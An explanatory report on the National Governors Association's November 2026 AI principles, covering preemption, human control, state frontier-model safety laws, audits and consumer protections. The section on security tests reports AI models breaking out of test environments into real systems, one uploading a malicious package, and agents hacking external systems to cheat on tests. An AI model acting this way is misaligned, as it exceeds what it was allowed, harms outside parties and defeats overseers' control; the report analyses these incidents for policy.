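# The National Governors Association's AI principles of November 2026

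## Who issued the principles, and why in November 2026

On 22 November 2026 the National Governors Association (NGA), the body through which the governors of US states and territories lobby the federal government, published a short statement of principles for governing artificial intelligence. A bipartisan group of governors within the NGA, called the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, drafted it. Under the council's central proposal, the federal government would handle the national and international risks that arise while companies develop AI, meaning while they design, train and test a model before anyone else uses it. States would keep their power over how AI is used, for example when an employer uses it to process job applications or a company offers a chatbot to children.

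The principles have no legal force. The council aimed them largely at Congress, where lawmakers had been arguing since spring 2025 over whether to override AI laws that states had already passed.

### The NGA and the standing of the principles

Governors founded the NGA in 1908, after a meeting with President Theodore Roosevelt about conservation. Its 55 members are the governors of the fifty states and of five territories and commonwealths, including Puerto Rico and Guam. The association trains new governors, shares policies that have worked in one state and might work in another, and lobbies. State dues pay for the lobbying. According to the NGA's *State/Federal Relations*, this includes regular contact with congressional leaders and senior administration officials.

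According to the National Governors Association's *A Governor's Guide to NGA* (2013), the chair passes from one major party to the other every year, and the vice chair, who always comes from the opposite party, automatically becomes the next chair. When the governors met in Oklahoma City in the summer of 2026, Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat, succeeded Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, a Republican, as chair. Mike Braun of Indiana, a Republican, became vice chair.

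The NGA's publications are not binding on anyone. Its staff lobby for the positions that governors take. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *National Governors Association* says that through this work the NGA "attempts to persuade Congress". Congress may ignore those positions, and so may member governors, who can still sign or veto any AI bill their legislatures pass.

How fully an NGA position reflects the views of all 55 governors depends on how the NGA arrived at it. Under the rules in the 2013 guide, a proposed policy went out to every governor at least 15 days before a winter or summer meeting. It needed a majority in a committee and then the votes of two-thirds of the governors in attendance. For urgent matters, a standing committee or the Executive Committee (the nine governors who run the association) could adopt an interim policy, which the governors then reviewed at their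 next meeting. The NGA followed a similar process in February 2025 to set its lobbying priorities for the year. Three task forces drafted the list, the Executive Committee approved it, and the resolution of the National Governors Association (2025) put it before the general membership for approval.

By the NGA's account, the AI principles went through a shorter process. In its press release of 22 November, *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), the NGA says it "announced" principles "developed through" the council, and under the headline it says the council issued "policy recommendations". In describing the principles' origin, the NGA names four governors but mentions no vote by the membership or the Executive Committee. Moore says in the release that governors "from across the country agree" that AI brings both opportunities and risks. Few governors would dispute that, and it doesn't show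 that the other 51 endorsed any of the principles. The safest reading is that the council issued recommendations and the NGA published them under its own name.

The principles are more than the private opinion of the council's four leaders. Three of the four, Moore, Braun and Josh Stein of North Carolina, also sit on the NGA's Executive Committee for 2026–27, according to the National Governors Association's *Highlights From the 2026 NGA Summer Meeting* (2026). The council could also draw on formal NGA policy about federal attempts to displace state law. *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (Charles, 2026), an article critical of the governors on the conservative site Townhall, reports that the principles include a warning that governors will judge any such attempt against the NGA's Principles of Federalism. The NGA first adopted the Principles of Federalism in 1993 and last revised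 them in September 2026. They are permanent policy until the Executive Committee votes to amend or revoke them.

### Federalism and preemption

Federalism is the division of governing power between the federal government and the states. The US Constitution lists the federal government's powers and reserves the rest to the states, so states write most of the law on crime, contracts, schools, insurance and public health. But the two levels often have power over the same subject, and when a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails. Lawyers call this preemption. State officials can no longer enforce a preempted law, even if the state never repeals it.

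Suppose a state requires employers to tell job applicants when software, rather than a person, has scored their applications, and Congress then passes its own AI law. If that law sets a national minimum and lets states go further, the state's rule stays in force and applicants there still get notice. If it forbids states to regulate hiring software, employers can stop giving notice unless Congress has written a national notice rule. A moratorium, which bans states from making or enforcing certain AI laws for a fixed period, also lets employers stop giving notice unless Congress pairs it with federal rules.

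There is a serious case for preemption. Companies offer the same AI model in every state at once, and large companies can absorb the cost of satisfying fifty legislatures more easily than start-ups can. In its Principles of Federalism, the National Governors Association accepts that federal intervention is sometimes necessary, but holds that preemption "must be the exception rather than the rule" and that only an Act of Congress may bring it about. When Congress does preempt state law, the NGA wants it to go no further than a clearly stated national goal requires, and to let states with stricter standards continue to enforce them. The governors also concede that states cannot nullify a federal law, so they have to persuade Congress before it acts.

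The September revision was the first to name AI, which it listed among the areas where the NGA expects conflict with Washington. Stein and Phil Scott, the Republican governor of Vermont, had worked on the new text over the summer, according to Stateline's *Governors and lawmakers say they’re getting serious about states’ rights* (2026). AI was only one of their reasons, as both their states had recently sued the Trump administration over its attempt to make more than $1 billion in disaster aid depend on changes in how states count ballots. The governors who turned to AI that autumn had already spent months on the wider question of what Washington may demand of a state.

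### Two years of attempts to override state AI laws

The dispute over AI began in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of most state AI laws. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and had written the bill, but seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also opposed the moratorium and wrote to the party's leaders in Congress asking them to remove it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate struck it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

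Efforts to preempt state AI laws continued after the vote. Later that month the Trump administration published an AI action plan in which, according to Government Technology, it threatened the federal funding of states whose AI laws it considered restrictive. In the autumn Republican leaders in Congress looked for another bill to which they could add a preemption clause, and chose the annual defence bill. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general, the officials who enforce consumer law in their states, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the clause. Congress passed the defence bill without it.

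President Donald Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found onerous, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from the states on that list. The money came from a programme of about $42 billion that pays for internet connections in places that lack them, so rural states had a lot to lose.

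Five national organisations of state and local officials objected in the *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order*, published by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. They cited bipartisan state laws that protect children, support workers and prevent fraud. The signatories included the National Conference of State Legislatures and the organisations representing cities and mayors, but not the NGA. The NGA needs the support of governors from both parties, so it is slow to oppose a sitting president, which makes its principles of November 2026 more pointed. In March 2026 the administration had returned to Congress with a legislative framework that again called for preemption.

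### From Moore's announcement to publication

By September 2026 many governors, who had spent a year defending their AI laws against the federal government, were also complaining that it was writing none of its own. Executives of AI companies were warning in public that the technology could threaten humanity's existence. On 16 September Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, called on Congress to create a national framework for AI development, with whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, while Trump was calling such worries about AI a hoax (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, Salt Lake Tribune). Eight days later, ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reported a joint appeal over risks to national security and infrastructure. Governors in Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia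 took their own steps that same month.

Moore announced the group on 1 October. In an interview with the Associated Press after a conference in Baltimore, he said that he and Braun would develop an AI framework together and that other governors from both parties planned to join. *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (Sloan, 2026) reports two complaints: that Congress had left Washington until after the midterm elections without passing anything on AI, and that Trump had met AI executives at the White House that week, a gathering Moore dismissed as a "billionaire boys club". Moore said that "in the absence of" federal leadership, "the governors cannot just sit on our hands".

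The charge of inaction is fair to Congress but somewhat less fair to the White House, because Trump and the executives had just signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the companies' work. The accord is voluntary, though, and Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry for policing itself. Moore had political reasons to draw the contrast, since he was up for re-election that November and observers have long mentioned him as a possible presidential candidate, though he says he is not running. That is why it matters that Republicans joined him.

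Two Democrats, Moore and Stein, and two Republicans, Braun and Cox, came to lead the council. Stein had just helped to rewrite the NGA's policy on federalism. Cox had argued for years that states should take power back from Washington, and told Stateline in August that he was proud of Republicans who still believed in federalism "even when the president is doing things that they want". The council's name, though, uses the administration's own phrase, "American AI dominance", which appears in a heading of the March 2026 framework, as the NGA's *In Summary* reproduces it. Whatever the reason for the choice, the name makes it harder to portray the council as an opponent of the industry or of the president.

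The council finished in just over seven weeks. On 18 November Moore and Cox were in Park City, Utah, at the NGA's two-day forum for new governors, which drew 14 sitting governors and 19 governors-elect, according to the National Governors Association's *ICYMI* (2026). The NGA published the principles four days later, on a Sunday, and the four leaders appeared on Bloomberg's weekend programme to urge Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

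The date suited the NGA's two audiences, incoming governors and the new Congress. Nineteen people were about to take office as governors and still had programmes to write, and the NGA said in its release that it hoped the principles would make state AI rules more consistent with one another. A separate NGA working group had timed its roadmap on AI and jobs for the same new governors. The NGA also addressed the "incoming Congress", the 120th, which voters elected on 3 November 2026 and which takes office in January 2027. Trump remains president, and any AI law will need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

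A vote of the full NGA membership would probably have had to wait until the winter meeting, which the association traditionally holds in February. By then the new Congress would already be at work. On the day the principles came out, a leading House Republican said the outgoing Congress could still pass a pending bill with a three-year preemption clause before the end of the year.

### The principles

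Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’: US governors set AI principles*, a report on the technology news site The Next Web, counts six principles. Stanciuc begins with the division of roles between Washington and the states. Charles begins with the call to "Advance innovation AND protect the public", capitals included, which is the document's own wording. Stanciuc also relays a report by Bloomberg that the council wants independent safety reviews of advanced models and a duty on developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. Those are the most specific requests in the plan, and the six principles are broader. In Stanciuc's order, and in plain words, they are:

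1. The federal government should address the national and international risks of AI development, while states keep the flexibility to protect people and to govern how people and organisations use AI.
2. Public policy should advance innovation and protect the public at the same time.
3. Governments should help workers who face disruption from AI.
4. Lawmakers should match safeguards to credible risks for which there is evidence, and review them regularly as the technology changes.
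5. Federal and state rules should not duplicate or contradict one another.
6. Rules should not favour large companies or keep smaller ones out of the market.

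## Human control and outside checks on advanced models

In the National Governors Association's press release, Moore says of the governors, "We agree that humans must stay in control." Stanciuc put the phrase in a headline but does not list human control among the six principles, and the passages Charles quotes from the document do not mention it. Neither article describes a request to Congress on the subject.

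Moore did not say what humans should control, or which humans. He could have meant that a person should make or review every important decision about someone's life. He could also have meant that people should be able to notice when an AI system misbehaves and stop it, or that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how AI develops. Each would need a different law, and a law that secures one may do nothing for the others. A California rule on health insurance and a series of accidents during security tests in 2026 show how much these goals differ.

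### A medical decision

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before paying for it, and many use software to help. California's SB 1120, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, allows the software to sort requests and summarise records but bars it from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that the care is unnecessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

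Suppose a doctor asks for twenty days in a rehabilitation centre for a woman who has broken her hip. The insurer's software, using the records of thousands of similar patients, predicts that she will need twelve. The prediction does not account for the fact that she lives alone, up three flights of stairs. Under SB 1120, the insurer cannot cut her stay on the basis of the prediction. A clinician has to review her case and take responsibility for the decision.

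Human control here means that a person makes the decision. An off switch would not help the patient, because software that works as its designers intended and is right on average may still be wrong about her. By the time the insurer had noticed a pattern of bad predictions and withdrawn the software, she would already be at home. She also does not need the government to direct how the software company built its model. SB 1120 regulates how the software is used, and the council wants to leave regulation of use to the states.

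Under such a rule, a clinician can still sign whatever the software recommends, and has a strong reason to when there are hundreds of files to clear in a day. SB 1120 makes this harder to hide by letting state regulators inspect the software and by specifying what the clinician should consider. A regulator could ask how long reviewers spend on each file and how often they overrule the software. Unless the software is remarkably good, reviewers who never overrule it are not really reviewing its recommendations.

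### Security tests that reached real systems

AI developers test how well their models can hack by having them attack a practice target, usually a purpose-built network cut off from the internet. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during such tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code for their own products.

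Anthropic did not put all the blame on the misconfiguration, which was a human mistake. The models had come across evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company judged this behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers intended. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

Other developers had similar trouble. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, describes reports of several AI agents breaking out of their containers and hacking external systems to cheat on tests. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, issuing commands and acting on the results. By November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even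 stronger* (2026) reported dozens of recent escapes from testing environments.

A rule like SB 1120 would have done little here. An agent can issue commands far faster than a person can read them, and a reviewer who believed the target was a simulation would probably have approved the attacks, since attacking was the assignment. The testers needed to know what the model was connected to and have a way to cut it off. This kind of control, detecting and stopping a system, depends on fairly ordinary measures: isolated networks, alarms that go off when traffic leaves the test, and somebody on duty with the authority to end the run. Detection comes first because the person on duty needs a reason to end the run.

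### Who decides how companies develop AI

The incidents also strengthened the case for political control. On 3 September the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models called the incidents "a warning shot to us all". Their joint statement, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), asked AI companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing development, with third parties able to verify compliance. The sponsors wanted companies to hold back until progress on safety had overtaken the race for more capable systems.

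The request is an odd one from legislators, because it leaves the companies to decide how fast development goes. The five sponsors said they expected the technology to move faster than governments could, but did not see the framework as a replacement for government action.

Newsom's administration drew a different conclusion in recommendations it released on 18 November, four days before the NGA published the principles. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order a company to shut down a model immediately in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. California's Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting the state's Office of Emergency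 Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. The report also recommends that companies develop containment protocols and have them verified, because an official's shutdown order works only if the company's engineers can carry it out.

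The recommendations fit poorly with the council's division of roles. Standards for training and a cap on self-improvement concern development, and the council wants the federal government to address the national risks of development. If Moore's phrase means that elected governments should direct development, the council's plan would give most of that power to Congress and the president. The current president has called fears about AI a hoax. Sloan notes that states, for their part, have limited power over a technology that spans the country and the globe. California can set rules for companies that do business there, and many of the largest are based in the state, but most states have much less leverage.

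### Outside evaluators and incident reports

The two measures that Bloomberg attributed to the council, independent safety reviews and incident reports, are narrower than any of this. Both help people find out what is going on, but neither would by itself give anyone the power to stop a model or overrule its decisions.

The reports differ on what outsiders would do. Stanciuc, relaying Bloomberg, writes of "independent safety reviews", while Charles reproduces a post on X that refers to "independent evaluations or audits". In an evaluation, outsiders test the model itself. They might try to get it to help with a biological weapon, or place it in a mock company network and watch what it does. An audit checks whether the company ran the tests it promised, guards its models against theft, and reported what went wrong. A company can pass an audit and still release a dangerous model if it faithfully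 follows a weak safety plan, and a model can do well in tests even if its developer fails to protect it from theft.

The published accounts of the plan leave most of the design open. They do not specify who would choose or pay the evaluators, and an evaluator who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. They also do not specify how much access evaluators would get. Someone who can only converse with a model, as a customer does, could not have discovered that a test network was connected to the internet. The accounts also omit whether the review would come before a model's release and what would follow from a bad result. Someone would also have to receive the incident reports, most naturally a federal agency, though that is an inference from the council's division of roles.

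The bill already before Congress, the Great American AI Act, answers several of these questions. It grew out of a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would require large developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to company records, personnel and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The auditors would check whether each company was following its own published safety plan.

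Under the federal part of the arrangement, as the legal research institute LawAI describes it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would leave NIST, receive $100 million a year and administer both the system of outside verifiers and the transparency rules. LawAI calls this role "quasi-regulatory". This is close to what governors who want Washington to handle the risks of development are looking for, but the same package includes the three-year preemption of state laws.

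A requirement to hire an auditor does little if anyone can claim to be one, and California has been working on the supply of evaluators. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. He has told state agencies to speed up work on both.

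### The state laws and the White House accord

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the oldest state law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" developer, one whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of such risks from models that it uses internally.

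SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Because of that last clause, state law already covers the loss of human control, in the sense of people being unable to stop a system.

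The law requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to disclose how far they were involved in assessing each new model. It does not require an independent evaluation, so a developer could disclose that third parties were hardly involved.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version borrows California's thresholds and much of its language, but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reports will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final text omits the third-party audits required in earlier versions of the bill.

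Illinois enacted a law requiring audits in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require large developers to retain an independent auditor every year. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin only in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a "high-level summary", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It must also give the full report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general on request. Incident reports go to the same two offices, according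 to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

Of the three laws, only California's is in force in December 2026, but the template is spreading. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes another law with the same thresholds, whose ban on retaliation against whistleblowers took effect on 1 October.

The White House accord of late September is voluntary. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

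| Measure | Who is covered | What they must report | How fast | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governors' plan, as reported | Developers of advanced models | Serious security breaches and safety incidents | No deadline reported | Independent safety reviews | None reported |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Disclosure of any third-party role | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
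| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same threshold as California | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Disclosure of any third-party role | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers, with audits for large ones | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Annual audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
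| White House accord | Six companies that agreed to it | No binding duty | No binding deadline for incidents | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | None |

Soon after the accord was signed, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December announcement partly answers this objection by promising minimum standards, but a company that ignores them breaks no law.

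The state penalties are not heavy either. A fine of $1 million would be 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just large enough to qualify, with revenue of $500 million, and a much smaller share for a company such as Google. Bad publicity might worry these companies more, but California exempts the incident reports from public records requests. The public will see only an annual summary, without the companies' names, which the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027.

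Developers report their own incidents, so the state may depend on employees to reveal those that a company has kept quiet. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on these risks and warn the authorities of a serious danger or a violation, and it lets those employees sue. The Illinois law also protects whistleblowers, but the final RAISE Act does not. Cox asked Congress for whistleblower protections in September, but they are not among the council measures that Bloomberg reported.

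The principle is no longer very controversial among developers. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* names the reporting of serious safety incidents as one of the core elements on which California, New York and Illinois have aligned, and urges other states to follow them. It warns against "chaos at the state level", which SB 53 already partly addresses. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that complies with the federal rule then also satisfies the state one, even if it sends nothing to California. New York's new office has a similar power. The council's principle against duplicate rules seems to call for this kind of arrangement, which works without preemption (discussed in a later section).

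### Incidents that the laws would miss

The accidents of summer 2026 are a good test of the state laws, and on the facts that Anthropic disclosed they would probably not have triggered a mandatory report under SB 53. The law counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm;
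- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's account mentions no deaths or injuries, and nothing near $1 billion of damage. The company also found no concealment, so the clause on deception is hard to apply. Models broke into the systems of real organisations, and one model put malicious software where strangers could download it, yet the public learned of this because the company chose to disclose it. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same four categories, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference.

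Another gap concerns the theft of a model's weights, the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading American model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft to the Office of Emergency Services unless death, injury or catastrophic harm followed.

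The council's phrase "serious security breaches," as reported by Bloomberg, could close both gaps. It would naturally cover stolen weights, and it could also cover a model's intrusion into somebody else's computers, depending on the definition Congress would have to write. If the definition required serious harm, companies could apply it easily, but the government would learn of a fault only after somebody had suffered from it. If it included near misses, there would be far more reports, many of them trivial, and some agency would need the staff to read them. After the summer's events, including near misses seems the better choice, and California's November recommendations are closer to that approach because they propose expanding incident reporting.

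The deadline would matter in a case like the malicious package. Programmers can download a package within minutes after it appears, so a report after 15 days would come too late to warn most of them. A company that reports within 72 hours will know less about what happened, but this only makes the report somewhat less precise, and both California and New York let developers amend it later.

### How much an audit can prove

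Many AI safety researchers doubt that an independent evaluation can establish that a model is safe. Financial auditors check a company's books against detailed rules that took decades to settle, but no equivalent rules exist for frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that some requirements in one blueprint for federal legislation, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on earlier steps that the blueprint never spells out. Those steps might include agreeing on how to measure danger and finding enough qualified people to do it. A legislature can set a deadline for an audit, but the science may not be ready by then.

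Tests can also miss dangerous abilities. Evaluators who get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may lack the knowledge or they may not have found the right way to ask. Anthropic's tests raise a harder problem, because the models behaved recklessly after being told that nothing around them was real. Behaviour may depend on whether a model thinks it is being tested, in which case a good result in the laboratory is limited evidence of how the model will act outside it. A favourable audit could then do harm by giving customers and legislators confidence that the evidence does not support.

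An audit can be useful without proving that a model is safe, and it doesn't require a settled science of AI safety. A building inspector can see that a house has no fire exit without being able to show that it will never burn down. Some of the faults behind the summer's incidents were just as ordinary. An outside auditor with access to the test network could have found that it was connected to the internet before any model did. Auditors can also check whether a company ran the evaluations it had promised, whether it fixed the faults those evaluations found, and whether its incident log matches what it told the state.

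The reply is sound but limited, and it affects how Congress should write the requirement. An audit that checks a company against its own safety plan, as the federal draft proposes, provides evidence about the company's conduct. It would be a mistake to let companies present the audit as a certificate for the model, or to excuse them from liability because they passed. The same limit makes publication important, because a "high-level summary" of the kind Illinois requires could leave out the detail other experts need to judge how thorough the auditors were.

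Independent testing also carries risk, since the summer's accidents happened during tests. UK government testers reported a case separate from Anthropic's four. If Congress requires outsiders to test dangerous capabilities, more organisations will run powerful models against practice targets, and each will need properly sealed networks. SB 53 requires the developer to report incidents, but the developer might learn of an escape at an evaluator's laboratory only if the evaluator tells it. The evaluator, like any member of the public, may file a report but does not have to. A federal rule that requires only developers to report, as the council's plan reportedly would, could likewise leave such an escape unreported.

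## Protection of consumers

In the press release, Moore says that "we must protect our people – especially workers, consumers and our kids". The passages Charles quotes from the principles call more broadly for protecting "the public" while advancing innovation. They also warn that the country "will not win the AI technological race" unless people trust the technology and expect to benefit from it.

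These aims do not commit a governor to signing any consumer law. The only specific request is that Congress leave the regulation of AI's use to the states. Neither Stanciuc nor Charles reports a request for any particular consumer right, such as a right to know when a chatbot is answering or to appeal a decision that software influenced. The Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Protecting Marylanders in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* sets out a slightly more specific framework for Maryland, which names bias and deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) as harms to residents.

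The benefits of the council's plan for consumers would depend on their states' current and future laws. Utah requires some businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI. Colorado has written duties for companies that use software in consequential decisions (those that strongly affect a person's life). Tennessee bans the unauthorised use of a person's voice, including AI imitations.

Suppose an online lender operates in all three states. Its chatbot answers applicants' questions online and by phone, and a separate model scores their applications. A woman applies for a $15,000 loan to buy a car. She earns $4,300 a month, but the lender's file lists her income as $3,400, and the lender turns her down based on the model's score.

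### Utah's disclosure law

Cox signed Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act in March 2024, and it took effect that May. It covers generative AI, software that creates text, speech or images. The act originally required people in licensed occupations to disclose prominently when clients were dealing with such software. Other businesses had to disclose this only if a customer asked.

The legislature narrowed both duties in 2025. A business now has to answer only when a customer clearly and unambiguously asks whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. Members of licensed occupations must disclose this without being asked only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those that involve health or financial data and personal advice that someone might rely on. A business is also safe from enforcement if its chatbot makes clear, at the start and throughout the conversation, that it is AI.

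If the car loan counts as a consumer transaction under Utah law, the applicant is entitled to a truthful answer when she types "Am I talking to a real person?" If she never asks, the lender doesn't have to tell her. A mortgage might be different, because Utah licenses mortgage brokers. A broker's chatbot that collected her financial information and recommended a particular mortgage would probably have to disclose that it was AI without being asked.

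The state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the act and can fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation. Breaking an order from the division or a court can cost up to $5,000 per violation. The applicant herself cannot sue under the act.

People who do not suspect that they are talking to a machine have the most to gain from disclosure, but they are the least likely to ask. The protection from enforcement partly makes up for this. A line of text at the top of the chat window costs almost nothing, so a cautious business will probably add one rather than argue later over whether a customer's question was clear enough.

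The 2024 act also set up a state AI office, which can offer a company lighter penalties while it tries out a product under state supervision. Cox has since stated a broader aim, that AI should be "accountable in its impacts", according to *States must act*, a report in the Provo newspaper the Daily Herald. Disclosure adds only a little accountability in the applicant's case, because learning that the chatbot was software will not tell her why the lender refused the loan. The act is also temporary, although the legislature moved its expiry date from May 2025 to July 2027.

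### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed a much more ambitious law in May 2024. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, it was the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on the developers of "high-risk" AI systems and on deployers, the companies that use them. The duty was to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software disadvantages people because of their race, sex, age or a similar characteristic. A lender using such a system would have needed a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments, even if no one had complained.

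No company ever had to comply with the Colorado law. Polis had reservations when he signed the bill and asked legislators to revise it before its planned start on 1 February 2026. They could not agree on how, and in a special session in August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026. In an executive order of December 2025, Trump singled out the law for criticism, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the law and replaced it with a narrower one.

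Colorado's new AI act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). It concentrates on what a company must tell people and what they can do after a bad result. The act covers software that processes personal data and whose output helps to "make, guide or assist" a consequential decision, Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026). The output must also "materially influence" the decision, so a program that only files an application is not covered. The areas covered include lending, housing, education, employment, health care, insurance and essential government services.

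In Colorado the car loan would go roughly as follows:

1. Before the model influences the decision, the lender gives clear notice that it uses such software and explains where to learn more. A prominent public notice is enough if applicants can easily find it.
2. The refusal is an "adverse outcome". The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, the text of the act, defines this to include a decision that denies a consumer access to an opportunity or service.
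3. The lender sends the applicant a plain-language description of the decision, including the part the model played and the rights she now has.
4. She asks for the personal data behind the decision, finds the wrong income and has it corrected. She cannot demand a correction of the score itself, because the right does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores.
5. She asks for a person to review the refusal and reconsider it. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the lender has to offer this only so far as it is commercially reasonable.

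If a lender ignores an applicant who has the wrong income on file, she can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under Colorado's act. A violation is a deceptive trade practice, which carries a civil penalty of up to $20,000 under the state's consumer law. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix a curable violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. That may be enough for the applicant, since the lender will want to correct her income before the 60 days run out.

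The new act gives much less protection against a fault that affects many applicants. Suppose every income on file is right, but the model underrates people from certain neighbourhoods. Each person refused receives an accurate description of the decision and has no error to correct, and none of them can see the pattern. The impact assessments in the 2024 law might have revealed it before anyone applied. Laws against discrimination in lending still apply, but somebody has to gather enough refusals to prove a case.

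Businesses had complained that the old duties were too heavy, and they also object to the new ones. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on 11 August and took comments until 26 October. The drafts set standards for material influence, the notice that follows a refusal and what makes a human review "meaningful". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions go beyond the act, including a presumption about when software materially influences a decision. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw fairly objects that this statement is not binding and gives no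 examples of egregious violations.

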